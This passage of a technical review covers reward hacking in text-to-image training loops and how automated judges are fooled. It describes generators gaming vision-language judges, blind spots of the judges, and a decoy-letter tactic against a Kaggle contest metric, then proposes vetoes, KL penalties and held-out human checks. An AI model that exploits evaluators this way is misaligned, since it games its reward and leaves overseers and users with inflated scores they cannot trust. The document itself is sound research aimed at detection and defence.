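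A critique can also report a fault that doesn't exist. If the judge miscounts four apples as three in a correct image, the next version may have five. The same judge may then miscount the five as four and approve the incorrect image.

A stored lesson, such as a ComfyClaw skill, can then spread the judge's error to prompts where the judge had not yet made it.

More rounds of revision do not always improve an image, even when there is no clear judging error. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes an experiment in which the startup TryAI gave basic drawing tools to four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. One model made 27 attempts, and the revisions kept making the drawings worse. Poor drawing skill could explain this just as well as poor judgement could.

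### A prompt rewriter that scores its own results

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop built around one vision-language model, VILA-1.5-8B. VILA rewrites the user's prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws the result. VILA then scores the image from 0 to 5 on each of three questions, about its beauty, its likely appeal to people and its match to the original prompt.

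VILA writes eight versions of each user prompt. The loop adds up each version's three scores and trains VILA to prefer the version with the highest total over the one with the lowest. As the judge, VILA also compares its own evaluations with one another, and training favours those it rates as more convincing. After each round, the updated model becomes both the new rewriter and the new judge.

Yang and colleagues have the judge score each image three times and use the average. This reduces random error but leaves any bias in place, and the bias then affects both the next prompts and the next judgements.

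They measured the results with three outside scorers. The prompts come from the test set of an earlier rewriting system, Beautiful-Prompt.

| Prompt given to the generator | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP cosine with the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own prompt | 5.50 | 20.74 | 0.27 |
| Rewrite after training on examples | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite after one round of self-reward | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |
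| Rewrite after two rounds | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |

The aesthetic score rose by more than a point, PickScore hardly changed, and the CLIP cosine fell, even though one of the three questions was about how well the image matched the prompt. Most of that fall came from the examples of rewritten prompts, before the self-reward. The question about the match had some effect, because the cosine dropped to 0.22 when Yang and colleagues left it out.

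Leaving out the question about beauty made much less difference. The aesthetic score still reached 6.49, probably because the question about appeal also covered colour, lighting and style. The rewriter often used words such as "fantasy", "intricate" and "portrait". It turned "Astronaut rides horse" into a prompt for a fantasy portrait with more horses in the background. The rewrite also corrected an error in the original image, which showed the astronaut standing beside the horse.

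The outside scorers are only partly independent of the judge. Yang and colleagues first trained their judge on aesthetic ratings and on votes from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, so c is probably well above 0 for the first two measures. They also do not report the judge's own scores before and after training, so nobody can calculate how much of the judge's reward was inflation.

There is little sign that self-reward improved the judge. On Pick-a-Pic test pairs, it agreed with the human choice 48.0% of the time before any training, 66.1% after training on examples and 66.4% after the first round of self-reward. Even with 5,000 test pairs, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the last gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Better judgement is therefore unlikely to explain why the version with a self-updating judge reached an aesthetic score of 6.59,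 while a version with a fixed judge reached only 6.26.

Yang and colleagues also had 20 volunteers compare pairs of images. The volunteers preferred the final system to the version trained only on examples about 55% of the time, so the self-reward seems to have made the images slightly more attractive. Because the volunteers chose the more appealing image and did not rate how well it matched the prompt, the study doesn't show whether the final system followed prompts as well as the earlier version.

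### Errors that current judges miss

How often a certifying judge repeats a mistake depends on its blind spots. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) measured blind spots with a benchmark called FOCUS. For its image-generation half, they generated good images for 750 prompts, then used an image editor to plant one kind of error at a time, such as an extra chair, a misspelt sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked the results and discarded errors that were too obvious.

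Four judges, all at their highest reasoning setting, graded the images in several ways. When a judge graded one image at a time, Khan and colleagues counted a miss if it gave the flawed version the same score as the original. When a judge compared the two versions, they counted a miss if it did not choose the original alone. The table shows the percentage of misses. "Criteria" means that the judge assessed several named aspects separately, using a rubric when it graded single images.

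| Judge | One image, plain instructions | One image, criteria and rubric | Two images, plain instructions | Two images, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 32.1 | 31.5 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 34.3 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 37.9 | 36.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8 | 47.7 | 32.8 | 25.9 |

A faulty image that gets the same overall score as a correct one will pass any threshold the correct one passes, so the false-pass rate for subtle errors like these can be far above the 5% in the earlier calculation. But FOCUS does not give the rate for ordinary faulty images, because its errors were chosen to be hard to notice.

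The benchmark also includes harmless edits, which should leave the score unchanged. With plain instructions, Gemini's score for a single image changed after 45% of the harmless edits and 54% of the harmful ones. For the other three judges, the two rates differed by 9 to 14 percentage points. Some score changes counted as detected errors may therefore be random variation or a reaction to any edit at all.

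This also makes the advantage of comparing two images less certain. With separate criteria, the judges chose the original over a harmlessly edited version in 81 to 89% of cases, at least as often as they chose it over a flawed version. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to pick a winner even when two images are equally good, but random picks wouldn't favour the originals so strongly. The editing may therefore have left traces that counted against the edited images. All the candidates in a generation loop may have such traces, and comparing them could then work less well.

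More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. When they graded single images with criteria and a rubric, a medium amount worked best and a high amount led to more misses. In comparisons, more reasoning generally made the results worse. Khan and colleagues had no access to the reasoning itself, so the cause is unknown.

The written explanations that came with the Gemini judge's scores sometimes described an error even though the score did not fall, mostly when the judge was given one image at a time. A loop that stops on the score can therefore deliver an image even when the judge's explanation describes its fault. Reading the explanations would have caught only slightly more errors overall, though, so in most misses the judge had failed to detect the error.

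Khan and colleagues also gave judges a correct reference image. When the flawed image was an edited copy of that reference, Qwen gave it full marks in 27.8% of cases. With a different correct image as the reference, Qwen's rate fell to 17.3%, and Gemini's fell from 21.7% to 16.5%. Judges seem more likely to miss small errors when an image closely resembles a correct one, which could be a problem for agents that repair one part of an image and compare the result with the previous version.

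The Gemini judge missed the fewest planted errors in nearly every image test, but Gemini models also created those errors. One wrote the editing instructions and another carried them out. Human checks reduce the risk that this favoured the judge, but the ranking would be more convincing with errors from several sources.

### When the second judge is wrong

A second judge is useful only if its own scores are meaningful. In the EditThinker study, the gains measured with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks were 0.79 and 0.52 times those measured with the GPT judges. In the best-of-16 model this ratio is (1 + c)/2, so a lower value would suggest that the judges' errors are less alike. But the ratio can also change if the judges use their scales differently, and we can't separate that effect from shared error using the scores alone.

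Fixed benchmarks are also subject to what researchers call benchmark drift, in which an automatic evaluator may agree well with people on images from the generators of its time but less well on images from later ones. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling what a generator draws, gives an example. The GenEval benchmark marked 227 of the method's images as failures, but GPT-5.5 rechecked them and judged that 190 (83.7%) met the requirements.

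Unlike gaming, which inflates scores, GenEval's errors here lower the scores of good images. They can still lead developers to reject a better generator or train one to produce the older kind of image that the evaluator recognises. The size of the problem is uncertain because the second check also used a model instead of people. That check covered only the images that had failed, so it could raise the score but not reveal false passes. *EPIC* leaves its original GenEval score unchanged and relies mainly on GenEval2, a newer benchmark that Kamath and colleagues (2025) designed to address drift.

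Human evaluation remains the most direct check, but many papers have not used it. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers published at major computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen relied entirely on automatic measures, and many of the others showed people fewer than 100 samples per model. *MJ-Bench* (2024) fine-tunes generators on feedback from six judges and asks people to rate the six resulting images for each prompt. These ratings compare the judges by the images their feedback leads to, which accuracy on existing images does not measure.

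### Kaggle's "Drawing with LLMs"

Competitors in a contest have a strong reason to optimise the certifying judge directly. In "Drawing with LLMs", a contest run by the data science site Kaggle, entrants built systems that turn a written description into an SVG drawing. The code of an automatic metric for the contest is openly available, so anyone could run the judge on their own drawings as often as they liked and use the official measure as a guide.

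The code combines three scores:

score = T × 1.25VA / (0.25V + A)

V measures the match to the description. PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, answers multiple-choice questions about the drawing, and V is the average probability it gives to the correct answers. A is the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, divided by 10. T is a penalty for writing, which the code calculates by having the same PaliGemma model transcribe any text it finds:

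T = min(1, e^(4 − L))

L is the number of characters in the transcription. Up to four characters leave the score unchanged, but five reduce it by 63%, six by 86% and ten by more than 99%.

The metric has sensible defenses against several kinds of gaming. Before PaliGemma answers the questions, the code crops the drawing slightly at random, compresses it and blurs it, which should destroy most adversarial detail. The transcription uses a sharper version, so a word legible enough to influence the answers will probably trigger the penalty too.

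The penalty can still miss a short word that games the score, and it can punish a longer word that the user requested. The word "four" has exactly four letters, so the lettered picture with three apples would keep its full score if PaliGemma transcribed only that word. A correct drawing of a requested shop sign that says "BAKERY" would lose 86% of its score.

PaliGemma may also transcribe letters where there are none. If it outputs eleven characters for a detailed texture, T falls below 0.001 and a drawing with no text scores almost nothing. An entrant could guard against this by adding one clear letter as a decoy. If PaliGemma then transcribes only the decoy, T returns to 1. The letter is there only to influence the judge, not to improve the drawing. The code makes this tactic possible but doesn't show how many entrants used it or how well it worked.

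The aesthetic score, A, offers a more general way to game the combined score. With V = 0.8 and A = 0.5, the score before the text penalty is 0.714. Raising V by 0.1 increases it to 0.776, while raising A by 0.1 increases it to 0.750. Raising V has the larger effect, but it requires a drawing that fits the description better. The aesthetic predictor never receives the description, so one attractive background or border could raise A for many different drawings.

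Hidden test material limits this kind of optimisation, because an entrant who lacks the test descriptions and questions cannot tailor a drawing to them in advance. Timxjl's demonstration app, *text2svg-demo-app*, includes a folder of the contest's evaluation files, but the test file is only 15 bytes long, enough for column headings and not for a set of descriptions. Even with hidden questions, the judge is still not independent, because an entrant can practise on other questions with the same PaliGemma model and learn what it tends to answer.

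### When one judge is enough

Using a second judge costs money and time, and one good judge may serve both roles when the loop optimises only weakly. The best-of-n model supports this in part. It gives an expected inflation of

mₙ × Var(E) / √(Var(Q) + Var(E)),

where mₙ is again the average maximum of n standard normal draws. With Var(Q) = 1, the results are as follows.

| Candidates | Inflation with an error variance of 0.1 | Inflation with an error variance of 1 |
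|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.77 |

Choosing from fewer candidates reduces the inflation, but the share of the reported gain that comes from error is the same in every row, about 9% with the more accurate judge and 50% with the other. When the errors are normally distributed, weaker optimisation shrinks the real and false parts of the gain in the same proportion. The share falls only if the judge's errors are smaller relative to the real differences between the candidates.

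Weak optimisation is less likely than strong optimisation to find rare shortcuts. A shortcut that occurs in 1% of images has a 4% chance of appearing in a batch of four and a 63% chance in a batch of 100. ImageRSI optimises weakly, rewriting a prompt at most twice, and its gains persisted under a held-out judge.

Using one judge to both guide and certify is also safer if the generator usually succeeds, since most accepted images are then correct even if the judge sometimes errs. For example, an image of four apples from a generator that counts well needs less checking than an image of a clock at exactly 4:45 from a generator that often gets clock times wrong. These conditions don't hold for long reinforcement learning runs or for search along the judge's gradient, because both can find images on which an otherwise accurate judge makes large errors.

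A judge can be good enough to pick the best of four pictures but not to certify that 90% of a system's pictures are correct. A bias that adds the same amount to every score does not change which picture wins, but it can push a faulty one over a fixed threshold. An inflated score also does less harm if the chosen picture will be checked before use by a person, who can reject it.

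## How rewards and final checks can be made harder to game

Developers can make a generation loop harder to game by changing the reward, limiting how much training can change the generator, or checking the finished images more independently. Each remedy removes only some errors, and most make training slower or more expensive.

### Vetoes for known faults

Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev with rewards from a preference model, a checklist of what the prompt asks for, and, for strict prompts only, questions about unrequested additions. They then examined 205 failures of the best resulting model and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photorealism in place of a requested style.

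A single image is enough to detect garbled text, so a vision-language judge, Qwen3.6-27B, checks each picture on its own for garbled, misspelled or meaningless writing. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward checks for warped objects in a similar way. Drift towards photorealism is harder to recognise in one picture, because an illustration can be fairly realistic without being wrong. The judge therefore compares the new picture with one that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, and picks the more photorealistic one. It compares them in both orders, and only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

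If either check finds a fault, it cancels any preference reward above the average:

z̄ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the image's preference score, normalised so that the batch average is 0, and v is 1 if a check found a fault and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a score of 1.3 drops to 0, while a score of −0.4 stays the same.

Under the veto, an image earns nothing for passing the checks. Ban and colleagues also tried adding a reward for every clean image, which worked much worse. The resulting generator beat the base model in 52.6% of comparisons, against 63.5% with the veto. With PickScore as the preference reward, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. An added reward gives the generator something new to exploit. For example, it could avoid misspelling a sign by leaving out the text the user wanted.

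### What the vetoes changed

Two outside judges compared images from each trained generator with images from the base model on 1,000 prompts from real users. The table shows how often each trained generator won.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference model and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
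| The same, with questions about additions for strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the weights from the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from combining the preference model with the checklist. The questions about additions clearly helped under Gemini but barely helped under GPT-5.4. The vetoes made no measurable difference to the overall win rate, given each figure's margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

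The vetoes did change why the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with vetoes, up from 3% without them, and following the prompt accounted for 16%, up from 9%. This suggests that the vetoes reduced the faults they targeted, but Ban and colleagues do not report how often garbled text or photorealistic drift occurred with and without them. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

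The human votes on the Arena leaderboard are consistent with this. The base model scored 1,133 points, the generator without vetoes 1,190, and the averaged generator 1,202. About 57 of the 69 points gained came before the vetoes were added, and the last 12 are within the margin of error.

The vetoes require an extra image from the base model for some prompts, more calls to the judge and a second training run. They also cover only faults that someone has already noticed. In the lettered apple picture, a neatly written "four" is neither garbled nor misspelled, so it would pass the text check. The questions about additions might catch it, but they include a general question about unrequested details only for strict prompts. Ban and colleagues give "cat in red moccasins" as an example of an open prompt, which gets no such questions, and "four red apples on a table" looks like an open prompt too.

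Qwen3.6-27B performs both checks and answers the checklist, and Ban and colleagues also built their preference model from it. Garbled text that Qwen cannot detect could therefore earn a high preference score and escape the veto.

### Questions that depend on one another

The checklist in these experiments comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 310 long prompts with about 30 questions each. A language model writes the questions and records which ones depend on others. For the apples, the first question is whether the picture contains any, and the questions about their colour, number and position depend on it. If the answer is no, the other three count as failed without being sent to the judge.

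A dependent checklist gives no credit for the properties of an object unless the judge first finds that the object is present. If a picture contains no apples, only the word "apples" in red letters on a table, an ordinary checklist might give it 2/4 because something is red and something is on a table. The dependent checklist gives it 0/4. But if the judge mistakes the word for the fruit, the questions about the apples' properties count again and the picture may get 3/4. The score therefore depends more on the first answer, which is still as likely to be wrong.

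Ban, Xie and colleagues tested the dependencies by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without them, together with PickScore. The model trained without them won 45.8% of comparisons against the model trained with them. Replacing the questions for each prompt with 15 general ones reduced performance by 3.4 points. Both effects are modest, but they were measured with an outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rather than with the reward itself.

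A checklist of required content can also encourage clutter. In Ban and colleagues' later experiments, one prompt was for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained with both the checklist and a preference model added a solid wooden toy horse to the table. A solid horse makes it easier to answer yes to a question about whether a toy is present, even though it contradicts the prompt. Questions about unrequested additions address this, but asking them for every prompt removed harmless background detail and lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

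### Whether splitting a question removes an error

Splitting a question helps when the new questions direct the judge to different evidence, as the questions about each hand of the clock did. Otherwise the error remains. For example, if a judge accepts the written word "four" as a count, asking separately about colour and position doesn't correct the count.

When a score is the share of questions an image passes, adding questions makes each false pass worth less. It also lowers the penalty for each real fault, so a generator may lose little by leaving a fault uncorrected. Requiring an image to pass every question avoids this problem, but each added question is then another chance for an ordinary error to fail the image.

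The available accuracy figures show how quickly they accumulate. Ban, Xie and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 generated images, about 18 per image. Qwen3.5-27B, their training judge, agreed with the person on 91.9%. If its errors were independent and equally common for every type of answer, a perfect image would pass all 18 questions only

0.919¹⁸ ≈ 22%

of the time. If the errors share a cause, a perfect image would pass more often, but so could an image with several faults, because one misleading word might produce several wrong answers at once.

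Asking the questions one at a time instead of all in one call made little difference. The answers agreed 93.8% of the time on average, so separate calls don't guarantee independent errors. The single call was also slightly more accurate and cheaper.

### Rules learned from human choices

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns one set of rules for all prompts instead of writing a checklist for each. It starts with 256 pairs of images from which people had picked their favourites. Gemini 3 Flash proposes reasons for the choices and turns them into reusable rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.

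The next step finds weights that predict the human choices. It minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ dᵢⱼ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

For pair i, yᵢ is 1 if people chose the first image and −1 if they chose the second, and dᵢⱼ is the difference between the two images' probabilities under rule j. wⱼ is the rule's weight, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant or uninformative rules to 0. The procedure keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that these rules still rank wrongly, and has Gemini propose more rules to explain those pairs. After ten rounds, the reward for an image is the weighted sum of its probabilities under the rules.

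On a benchmark of human choices, the rules raised Qwen's accuracy from 26.5% to 62.5%. Most of this rise comes from breaking ties, because Qwen often gave both images the same grade without the rules. If each tie counts as half correct, accuracy without the rules was 58.0%, and the gain is much smaller. Finer grades are still useful in a loop, which cannot learn from candidates with equal scores.

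Kao and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rules. The table shows results for short prompts on two benchmarks that test how well images follow their prompts.

| Training reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's training data | 71.6 | 62.7 |

For a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator trained on HPSv3 added an unrequested person, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. The generator trained on the rules kept to the requested objects. In a test, 30 people chose among images from four generators and picked those from the rule-trained generator 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The test used only 20 prompts, so other prompts might give a noticeably different figure.

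The rules replace an opaque score with criteria that a developer can read, so the developer could delete one that rewards glossy images. But the rules still come from people's choices and may reproduce the voters' tastes. One model also answers all 20 questions, so adding rules does not correct a bias in how that model reads an image.

Learning the rules took two to four hours on four GPUs, but using them takes more computation. A run with 10,000 prompts and four images per prompt needs 800,000 calls to the judge, and Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring one image takes about 20 times as much computation as it would with an ordinary reward model based on a vision-language model.

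### Different judges for different requests

Requested text needs a judge that checks spelling. When Ban and colleagues trained a second generator, Ideogram 4, they found that training could badly damage its ability to write text, so they added a separate reward. A vision-language model transcribes all visible text without receiving the prompt, which prevents it from filling in the expected words. Each requested phrase then gets

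0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall.

The first term, the exact score, is 1 if the phrase appears exactly and 0 otherwise. The second, the partial score, measures how similar the letters are. The third, recall, is the share of the phrase's words that appear anywhere. If a sign should read "FRESH APPLES" but reads "FRESH APLES", the exact score is 0, the partial score is about 0.95 and the recall is 0.5, for a combined score of about 0.39.

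This reward doesn't apply to prompts that request no text, so it neither encourages nor discourages writing in a picture of apples. It also doesn't penalize extra gibberish beside a correct sign. Ban and colleagues used the text reward in all their Ideogram experiments, so they have no comparison that shows how much it helped.

*Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft's report on a compact image generator, describes reinforcement learning on prompts chosen for separate abilities, including text rendering and prompt following. Specialising this way does not protect a generator from flaws in the general reward. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that uses an object-detection reward only on prompts about objects and a text reward only on prompts about text. The other rewards were PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, and the trained model won only 29.0% of comparisons with the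 base model.

Some formats allow checks that need no vision-language judge. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a system that produces web pages as well as ordinary images. For a web page, software can detect missing regions, overlapping elements and broken buttons directly from the rendered code, and no wording on the page can change these measurements. A photograph contains no comparable record of its objects, so checking whether it shows four apples, for example, still requires a visual judge.

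A simpler option is to instruct the judge to treat writing in an image as part of the content and never as evidence of what else the image shows. This takes almost no extra compute, but the general warning that Hwang and colleagues tried had little effect. A developer would have to test the specific instruction on images with misleading labels and on images with signs that the user requested.

### Limits on distance from the base model

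Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new generator, base generator)

The KL divergence measures how differently the two generators distribute their images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each image x the probability

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is its probability under the base generator and r(x) its reward.

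Suppose the base generator writes "four" on 1% of its apple pictures, and the judge gives these 0.12 points more than the rest. Without a penalty, the generator maximizes its score by writing the word every time. With β = 0.04, such pictures become e³, or about 20, times as likely relative to the others, so their share rises to 17%. With β = 0.12, it rises only to 2.7%. The penalty limits the exploit without identifying it, so it would hold back a correct fourth apple with the same 0.12-point advantage just as strongly.

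*GARDO* (2025) makes the penalty more selective. It applies a relatively strong penalty only to images whose reward is uncertain, as estimated with several reward models. It also updates the reference generator during training so that a weak starting point does not limit progress indefinitely. In its experiments, training without a penalty reached a high reward but did poorly on measures not used in training. The selective penalty reduced this problem without slowing learning. Adding a term that rewards variety raised a diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 in the GenEval experiment.

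The selective penalty needs extra reward models and depends on their scores disagreeing. If all of them give high scores to oversaturated colours, their scores agree and the penalty isn't applied.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, address the way that GRPO turns tiny score differences into strong training signals. They stop dividing by each group's own standard deviation and use

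A = sign(Δ) × |Δ|^(1 + γ),

where Δ is the image's difference from the group's average and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, a difference ten times as large has a hundred times the effect. A separate normalisation over the whole batch keeps training stable. Trained this way, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval, against 0.54 with the usual method and the same rewards. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* takes a simpler approach and discards groups whose scores hardly differ.

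Both methods reduce the influence of small random errors, but neither helps with an exploit that raises the score by a large amount. Sun and colleagues' formula would make such an exploit's effect stronger.

### Combining judges

Averaging several judges removes errors that they don't share. If each of n judges has an error variance of 1 and any two have an error correlation of c, the average has an error variance of

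c + (1 − c)/n.

Averaging the scores of four judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 0.25 times that of a single judge. If the correlation between judges' errors, c, is 0.5, averaging four judges reduces it only to 0.63, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't bring it below 0.5. Training judges on the same votes tends to raise c.

Ban, Xie and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0, all trained on human preferences. After training on this ensemble, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 52.2% after training on PickScore alone. They attribute the poor result to a bias toward attractive images that all four scorers share. Including HPSv3 and ImageReward may also have lowered the win rate, since training on either one alone produced a win rate of about 33%.

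A smaller combination of PickScore and the dependent checklist worked better, probably because the two measure different things. On FLUX.1-dev, training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on either one alone lowered the other. When people compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they preferred the model trained on this combination to the one trained on the four-scorer ensemble in 70.2% of votes, and to the untrained generator in 55.9%.

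### A final check in four steps

A better reward still leaves errors that the loop can find, so the finished images need a separate check:

1. Before generating anything, store the user's original prompt and write the checklist from it. Score the final image against these, even if the loop has rewritten the prompt.
2. Use a held-out judge from a different model family. It should have had no part in training, in choosing the final model or in writing the checklist.
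3. Give human reviewers a sample of the images that the guiding judge scored highest, mixed with a random sample, and hide the scores.
4. Use the reviewers' answers for the random sample to estimate how often the held-out judge errs on images from this loop, and correct the reported pass rate.

Existing systems already follow part of the first step. Ban and colleagues let a language model expand each prompt before generation but give the judges the user's original wording. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* also selects images against the original request. Neither paper compares the results with scores against the expanded prompt, so the size of the error this step prevents is unknown.

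The evidence for the second step is better. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash both chose the best of five saved versions of each generator and supplied the main results, and this selection can inflate those results. Gemini models also wrote the checklists. GPT-5.4, the second judge, did not choose versions or write checklists. The generator trained only on the preference model was about as good as the base model under Gemini, with a win rate of 50.7%, but clearly worse under GPT-5.4, at 41.7%. When PickScore supplied the preference reward, however, GPT-5.4 gave the generator without vetoes the higher win rate, 61.1% compared with 58.1% under Gemini. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the judges' different standards.

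Ban and colleagues also tested the averaged generator on 791 prompts from another benchmark. It still won 60.1% of comparisons, so its advantage was not limited to the prompts used to choose it.

The third step looks for faults where a gamed judge is least likely to report them. Ban and colleagues' review of 205 images was useful but covered failures instead of top scorers. An exploit that also fooled the evaluating judge would probably not have appeared among them. The number of images matters as well. If reviewers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen top scorers, the true fault rate among top scorers could still be about 5%, because a sample of that size would miss such faults altogether

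0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time.

For the fourth step, let p be the share of all images that the held-out judge passes, s the share of correct images that it passes, and f the share of faulty images that it passes. The true share of correct images is then

q = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge passes 90% of a loop's images. If it passes 95% of correct images and 5% of faulty ones, as it does on ordinary images, then about 94% of the loop's images are correct. If it still passes 95% of correct images but also passes 80% of faulty ones, because the loop has been optimized toward faults the judge misses, only about 67% are correct. This estimate becomes unreliable when the judge passes correct and faulty images at similar rates, and developers should then rely directly on the human verdicts.

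Ban, Xie and colleagues found that their training judge was 91.9% accurate on images from a generator that they had not trained against it. It could be less accurate on images from the trained generators. They also collected 1,899 human votes on images from the trained generators and a baseline. In all six pairings, the generator that Gemini 3 Flash ranked higher also won the human vote. This supports Gemini's ranking, but it does not give s or f for either judge. To measure those, people would have to answer the same checklist questions about images from before and after training.
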